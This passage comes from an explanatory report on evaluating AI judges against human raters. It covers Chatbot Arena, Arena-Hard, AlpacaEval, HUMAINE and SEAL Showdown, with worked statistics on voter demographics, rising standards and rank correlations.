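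It isn't clear how far these rates apply to choosing labels. Clicking "toxic" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers have less reason to cheat. Comparing two long answers takes more effort, though, and a click leaves none of the stylistic clues researchers most often use to spot AI-written text. Unusually fast completion could still point to AI use, but it could equally mean that the worker clicked at random.

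The effect on a judge's score is easier to calculate, because the language model acts like one more group of raters in a mixed pool. Suppose the judge agrees with people 70% of the time and with the other model 90% of the time. If a third of the labels come from that model, measured agreement is 76.7%. The human ceiling, which is how often raters agree with one another, also rises, but by less. If people agree 70% of the time with each other and with the model, and two AI-written labels match 90% of the time, randomly paired raters would agree 72.2% of the time. The judge would then appear to agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although both rates are actually 70%.

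AI judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with an early Claude model 94% of the time when both gave a clear preference, and with the experts 85% of the time. The early OpenAI and Anthropic preference datasets are unlikely to contain labels that raters got from chatbots, because both companies collected them before ChatGPT existed, but newer datasets could contain them.

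### When experts are the right standard

One could reply that a judge doesn't need to match everyone. For a maths proof or a medical answer, matching people who understand the subject is much more useful than matching a representative sample. The same is true when a judge must apply a detailed rulebook, since trained raters are more likely to know the rules.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides good evidence for this view. Researchers randomly assigned 165 American crowdworkers to labelling tasks, mostly from 14 published papers, and gave them written coding instructions. Language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, on both easy and hard tasks. Crowdworkers consistently agreed with the coders less. In the pronoun study, local students chose the right label 80.8% of the time, and the published costs imply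 that the crowdworkers did so about 69% of the time.

Both results concern tasks with a correct answer or written rules, so they don't show that experts should decide whether a joke is offensive or a chatbot's tone is pleasant. When Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the DICES panel, for example, the experts were usually stricter. An AI judge that enforces Google's policy should probably follow the experts, but one that predicts how users will react should follow the panel.

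"Expert" can also be a loose term. MT-Bench's graduate students were probably well qualified to check a maths answer, but had no obvious authority on what makes a good travel blog, one of the writing tasks. The 85% figure combines both kinds of question. It would be more informative to report agreement with experts on maths and coding separately from agreement with a broader pool of raters on writing and role-play.

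This matters more as researchers move away from crowdworkers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that crowdsourcing fell from 47% of labelling tasks in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025. The share done by students, specialists, colleagues and other named groups rose from 32% to 53%, and the share done by papers' own authors rose from 7% to 11%. These raters may well be more careful, but a pool drawn from a research group and its contacts is likely to be highly educated and may share many of the researchers' assumptions.

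## Public voting sites and leaderboards with known voters

Chatbot Arena is a free website where anyone can compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It has collected millions of votes, compared with about 3,000 from the experts behind MT-Bench. Developers have used its ranking to check whether AI judges agree with people. Arena doesn't record its voters' age, education or country, but two newer leaderboards, HUMAINE and SEAL Showdown, record such details. HUMAINE's results suggest that age has a greater effect than ethnicity or politics on which chatbots people prefer.

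### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and LMArena later put the total above 3.5 million.

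Arena ranks models with the same formula used to train reward models, but it scores each chatbot rather than each answer. It finds the scores that best fit all the votes and shows them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so closely matched models can share a rank. The calculation corrects for how often the site shows each pair of models, but not for who votes.

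To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles from each of two pairs of models. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 76% of the time. This is good evidence that most voters take some care, but it doesn't show whether they resemble the general public.

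### Judges that match Arena's ranking

Collecting thousands of votes for every new model takes time, so developers wanted an automatic test that would produce the same ranking. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built one called Arena-Hard in four steps:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Arena and removed duplicates, long conversations and everything not in English.
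2. GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts for qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy, and the researchers chose 500 high-scoring ones from 250 topics.
3. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, seeing each pair in both orders.
4. The researchers turned the judge's verdicts into a ranking and compared it with Arena's.

Testing a model this way cost about $20. How well the two rankings matched depended heavily on the judge. These are the results for 20 models:

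| Judge | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 |

When Li and colleagues adjusted both the votes and GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts for answer length and formatting, the correlation reached 0.99.

AlpacaEval, another popular benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers to about 800 instructions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers checked it against 20,000 human annotations, but they also cited its match with Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) raised the correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models by correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. Li and colleagues got 0.92 for the corrected version with their 20 models, so the correlation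 also depends on which models are tested.

The human judgments in these comparisons come from Arena's voters. They also wrote the questions for Arena-Hard, and a filter then favoured technical ones. Li and colleagues give "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring topic.

A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that a judge agrees with each group of voters. Suppose young voters prefer the stronger model's answer 75% of the time and older voters do so 55% of the time. Both groups would rank the models in the same order, so a judge that always chose the stronger model's answer would match both rankings. But it would agree with 75% of the young voters' choices and only 55% of the older voters'.

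The voters' tastes can also affect how developers train chatbots. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and argue that such testing could let companies publish only their best scores. A high rank may partly reflect how well a company has learned what Arena's voters like. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

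### What is known about Arena's voters

There is little evidence that Arena's voters are mostly AI enthusiasts, though they are often described that way. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they "anticipate" mostly hobbyists and researchers, which is a guess rather than a survey result. LMArena's undated *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers for each group.

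The public data show more about how people vote than about who they are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the most detailed analysis, uses a log of 1.8 million battles up to August 2024. For each vote, the log gives the time, the language of the prompt and a scrambled code based on the voter's network address, but not the voter's age, gender, education, politics or country. The number of voters is also uncertain, because one person can vote from several addresses and a whole office can share one.

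A few voters have a lot of influence. The most active 1% of voter codes in the log supplied 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. About 57% of those votes were on English prompts, compared with 77% of the conversations in the figures up to January 2024. The difference may mean that the pool has become more international, or it may arise because the two samples cover different sets of votes.

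Chiang and colleagues also sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medicine, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. This suggests that voters have varied interests, but not necessarily varied backgrounds, since a group of young programmers could ask about all of these subjects.

LMArena hides the models' names in its battles, which prevents people from voting for a favourite brand. It argues that this anonymity and a changing set of users reduce bias, but new voters don't make the pool more representative if the same kinds of people keep choosing to visit. More votes give a more precise estimate only of what visitors prefer.

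Post-stratification can't fix this, because nobody can reweight groups that the data don't identify. For the same reason, researchers can't use Arena's votes to measure whether a judge agrees more with young people than with old ones. But people may ask more honest questions if nobody knows who they are.

### Voters who become harder to please

A pool's judgments can change over time even if its demographics don't. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". Here is how fast that share rose:

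| Comparison | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

People seem to have raised their standards as chatbots improved. The share also rose among votes cast by the same person, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. Newcomers were harsher too, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

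Harder questions are a possible confounder. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty only lowered the main estimate from 1.71 to 1.63, but the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, so the controls may be incomplete.

The choice between two answers was much more stable. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Rising standards are therefore a small problem for rankings and a larger one for labels such as "acceptable". In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A judge that reproduced the earlier share would have looked too lenient a few months later, even though neither the judge nor the chatbots had changed.

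Experience with chatbots also seems to affect how people vote. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to reject both answers. A pool of enthusiasts might therefore be harder to please than the general public, even if both groups rank the chatbots in the same order.

### HUMAINE's known voters

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK for HUMAINE, which they describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited through Prolific, the company they work for, and balanced the sample across 22 overlapping groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. A young Hispanic Democrat, for example, belongs to three of these groups.

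Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. The conversation had to last at least three turns. Participants then picked the better model, or a tie, on four qualities and overall. The researchers collected enough comparisons to rank 28 models.

The statistical model gives each chatbot an overall skill score, then adjusts it slightly for the voter's age group, ethnic group and political group. To predict how a 60-year-old White Republican will vote, it adds the three adjustments to each chatbot's overall score and compares the totals. When there is little data about a group, the model keeps that group's adjustments close to zero, so a few unusual votes don't have much effect.

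Finally, post-stratification weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population. This invented example uses only age, and assumes that 25% of adults are under 35, 35% are 35 to 54, and 40% are 55 or over:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overall skill | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Adjustment, under 35 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Adjustment, 35 to 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustment, 55 or over | −0.20 | +0.10 |
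| Score if the age groups count equally | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Score weighted by population | 0.27 | 0.285 |

X's weighted score is 0.30 + (0.25 × 0.20) − (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.27. Post-stratification puts Y ahead because older people, who prefer it, are a larger share of the population than of the sample. The close final scores hide strong disagreement between age groups, with X leading by 0.33 among the youngest and trailing by 0.27 among the oldest.

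Post-stratification also assumes that the sampled people in each group resemble the rest of that group. A 70-year-old who does paid studies online may be more comfortable with technology than most people that age. HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender or education either.

Adding the three adjustments together could hide combined effects like those of race and gender in DICES. Petrova and colleagues checked for such effects in how often people chose a tie. Combined effects explained between 7% and 50% of the differences between groups, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. Some of the larger effects may be noise, since one combination in the UK, Black supporters of the Reform UK party, had only 26 observations. Because the check covered only ties, it can't show whether combined effects change which chatbot people prefer.

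### Which voters disagreed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged how far each model's rank in a group was from its overall rank. The last column of this table gives rough rank correlations calculated from those averages, assuming the differences follow a bell curve.

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank | Estimated correlation between a group's ranking and the overall ranking |
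|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places | 0.91 |
| Politics | 1.5 places | 0.97 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places | 0.98 |

The clearest example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

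With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's. The judge's ranking therefore differed from the voters' about as much as one age group's ranking is estimated to differ from everyone's in HUMAINE. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models, but a judge with a correlation above 0.9 can still match one age group better than another.

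The shift for politics was small, probably because most HUMAINE conversations were about other subjects. The most common were health, sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, but people who disagree about how a chatbot discusses immigration can still like the same answers about cooking.

HUMAINE also reveals little about safety, because ordinary conversations rarely give a chatbot the chance to say something dangerous. Participants chose a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall.

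### How close scores exaggerate rank shifts

A shift of 2.8 places can reflect a very small difference in preference. Suppose ten chatbots are ranked with three Elo points between each one and the next. If one gains ten points with older voters, it rises three places, but its chance of beating a previously equal rival increases only from 50% to 51.4%. If the gaps were 50 points, the same gain wouldn't change the order.

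In HUMAINE, the confidence intervals of Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, which ranked below the top two, overlapped closely, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Magistral's fall from second to tenth in the UK could therefore reflect a modest drop in its win rate. Its first place among young Americans is more impressive, because it had to overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led clearly overall.

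Chance also adds to the shifts. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average chatbot appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. A win rate based on 160 comparisons has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The statistical model reduces this noise by using everyone's votes to estimate overall skill, but some of the 2.8 places would probably appear even if all age groups had the same tastes. A permutation test like those used on DICES would show how many are due to chance.

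All three figures come from the same 28 chatbots and from groups of similar size, so close scores and chance don't easily explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the others. The finding that age matters most is therefore more reliable than the figure of 2.8.

Still, the cause may be differences in topic rather than taste. Participants chose their own topics, as PRISM's raters did, so older people may have asked about subjects that suited Gemini better. Testing this would require people of different ages to judge the same conversations.

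### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, the data-labelling company that supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People use a chat app that gives them free access to many models. The app occasionally asks them to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from a rival model, with both models' names hidden. They can skip the comparison or opt out of voting.

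The voters are volunteers in that sense, but they are also contributors to Outlier, a platform run by Scale. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, says that Scale can therefore verify their country, age, education, language and profession. Of the voters, 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over.

They are also highly educated, though perhaps less so than Scale suggests. The report says more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but that figure combines the "graduate" category (21.3%) with the "professional" category (35.3%), which Scale defines to include people with only a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field.

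Scale says it sees no strong skew towards enthusiasts, because about 60% of users have voted three times or fewer. Influence is less concentrated than on Arena, since people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95% of all votes. But infrequent voters can still differ from the public, because people who contribute to AI training data probably have more practice at comparing chatbots' answers.

### Ties between chatbots in small groups

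At launch, Gu reported several differences between groups:

- ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first place on every other continent. Gemini joined the tie in Africa and Oceania.
- ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50 and tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30. Gemini joined the tie among people over 50.
- Gemini did better with people who wrote in other languages than with those who wrote in English.

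Some of these differences may be artefacts of group size. On Showdown, as on Arena, a model ranks first unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. Smaller groups cast fewer votes, which makes the intervals wider and ties more likely.

GPT-5 Chat led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 53 points overall. A rough calculation from the published scores shows that if every group had the same preferences and voted at the same rate, the two models' intervals would overlap in any group with less than about 9% of the voters. Africa has 8.6% of the voters and Oceania has 2.1%, while every other continent has at least 11.6%. We would therefore expect Gemini's ties in Africa and Oceania if people there had the same preferences as everyone else.

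ChatGPT's lead in Europe is more informative. By the same calculation, its overall lead of 19 points over Claude would count as a tie in any group with less than about three-quarters of the voters. Europe has only a fifth, so ChatGPT would need to be about 36 points ahead to lead there.

Gemini's tie among people over 50 is also weak evidence by itself, because that group is small. But it matches HUMAINE's finding that Gemini did better with older people, and the two companies recruited their voters separately.

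### Is a liking for long answers a bias?

Showdown's published ranking also removes the effects of answer length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first.

The adjustment makes sense if long answers win because they merely look thorough. But some people may find a long, well-organised answer more useful, and the adjustment would then remove a real preference. If older people liked detail more than younger people did, for example, it could also hide part of a real difference between the age groups. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and the style-adjusted version of Arena-Hard have the same problem.

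### Differences by profession

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 Showdown votes and sorted the contributors into 12 professions using their résumés. Profession helped predict which model people preferred, even after the researchers controlled for the prompt's topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

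The result is highly statistically significant, but the effect seems small. After subtracting the improvement that extra variables produce by chance, the published test statistic implies that knowing a voter's profession improves predictions about as much as raising the probability given to their actual choice from 50% to 50.04% on every vote. This is an average, so the effect could be larger on particular tasks, such as coding.

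Profession may also affect preferences through the questions people ask. Legal and medical professionals asked much harder questions about their own fields than other people did. Controlling for a broad topic such as "health" doesn't remove this difference, because a surgeon's question about an operation and a patient's question about back pain both fall under that topic.

### Companies that sell access to raters

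Prolific and Scale both have a commercial interest in the idea that it matters who votes. Sacra's market analysis, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, identifies both companies as suppliers of human data for training AI. Prolific sells access to research participants, and a finding that age groups disagree gives customers a reason to buy a balanced sample. Gu's claim that popular leaderboards depend on hobbyists also promotes Scale's alternative, and the launch post gives no data about Arena's voters to support the claim. Arena has its own interests, since it has raised $250 million and works with the companies whose models it ranks.

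None of this means the results are wrong. Prolific has released HUMAINE's data, so other researchers can check its analysis. Scale doesn't let outsiders see the votes behind its ranking, and says it won't sell or share similar data until at least 60 days after collecting it. These restrictions make it harder for developers to train their models to rank well, but readers have to trust Scale's breakdowns by country and age.

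### Testing an AI judge against known voters

Neither company's reports compare an AI judge with the company's rankings by voter group. In HUMAINE, GPT-4.1 only described the conversations, after people had voted, and a smaller model warned participants who weren't making an effort. Scale used language models to classify prompts and job titles. It is therefore unclear whether the judges that match Arena's ranking agree more with younger or older voters.

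HUMAINE is the better starting point for a test because its data are public. Researchers could have an AI judge choose between the two models in each conversation, then calculate how often it agreed with people in each age group. With about 2,000 comparisons per group, they could detect a gap of roughly 3 percentage points. The result would also generalize better to people outside the study than one from DICES-350, because HUMAINE has thousands of voters in each age group, while DICES-350 has at most a few dozen raters in each racial group.

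HUMAINE's main weakness is that it can't provide a human ceiling. Every participant had their own conversation, so researchers can't measure how often two people of the same age would agree about the same answers. People aged 55 or over chose a tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35, and they may agree with one another less often. If a judge matched them less well, that alone wouldn't show that it favoured younger people's tastes. To find out, researchers would need several people from each age group to judge the same saved conversations.
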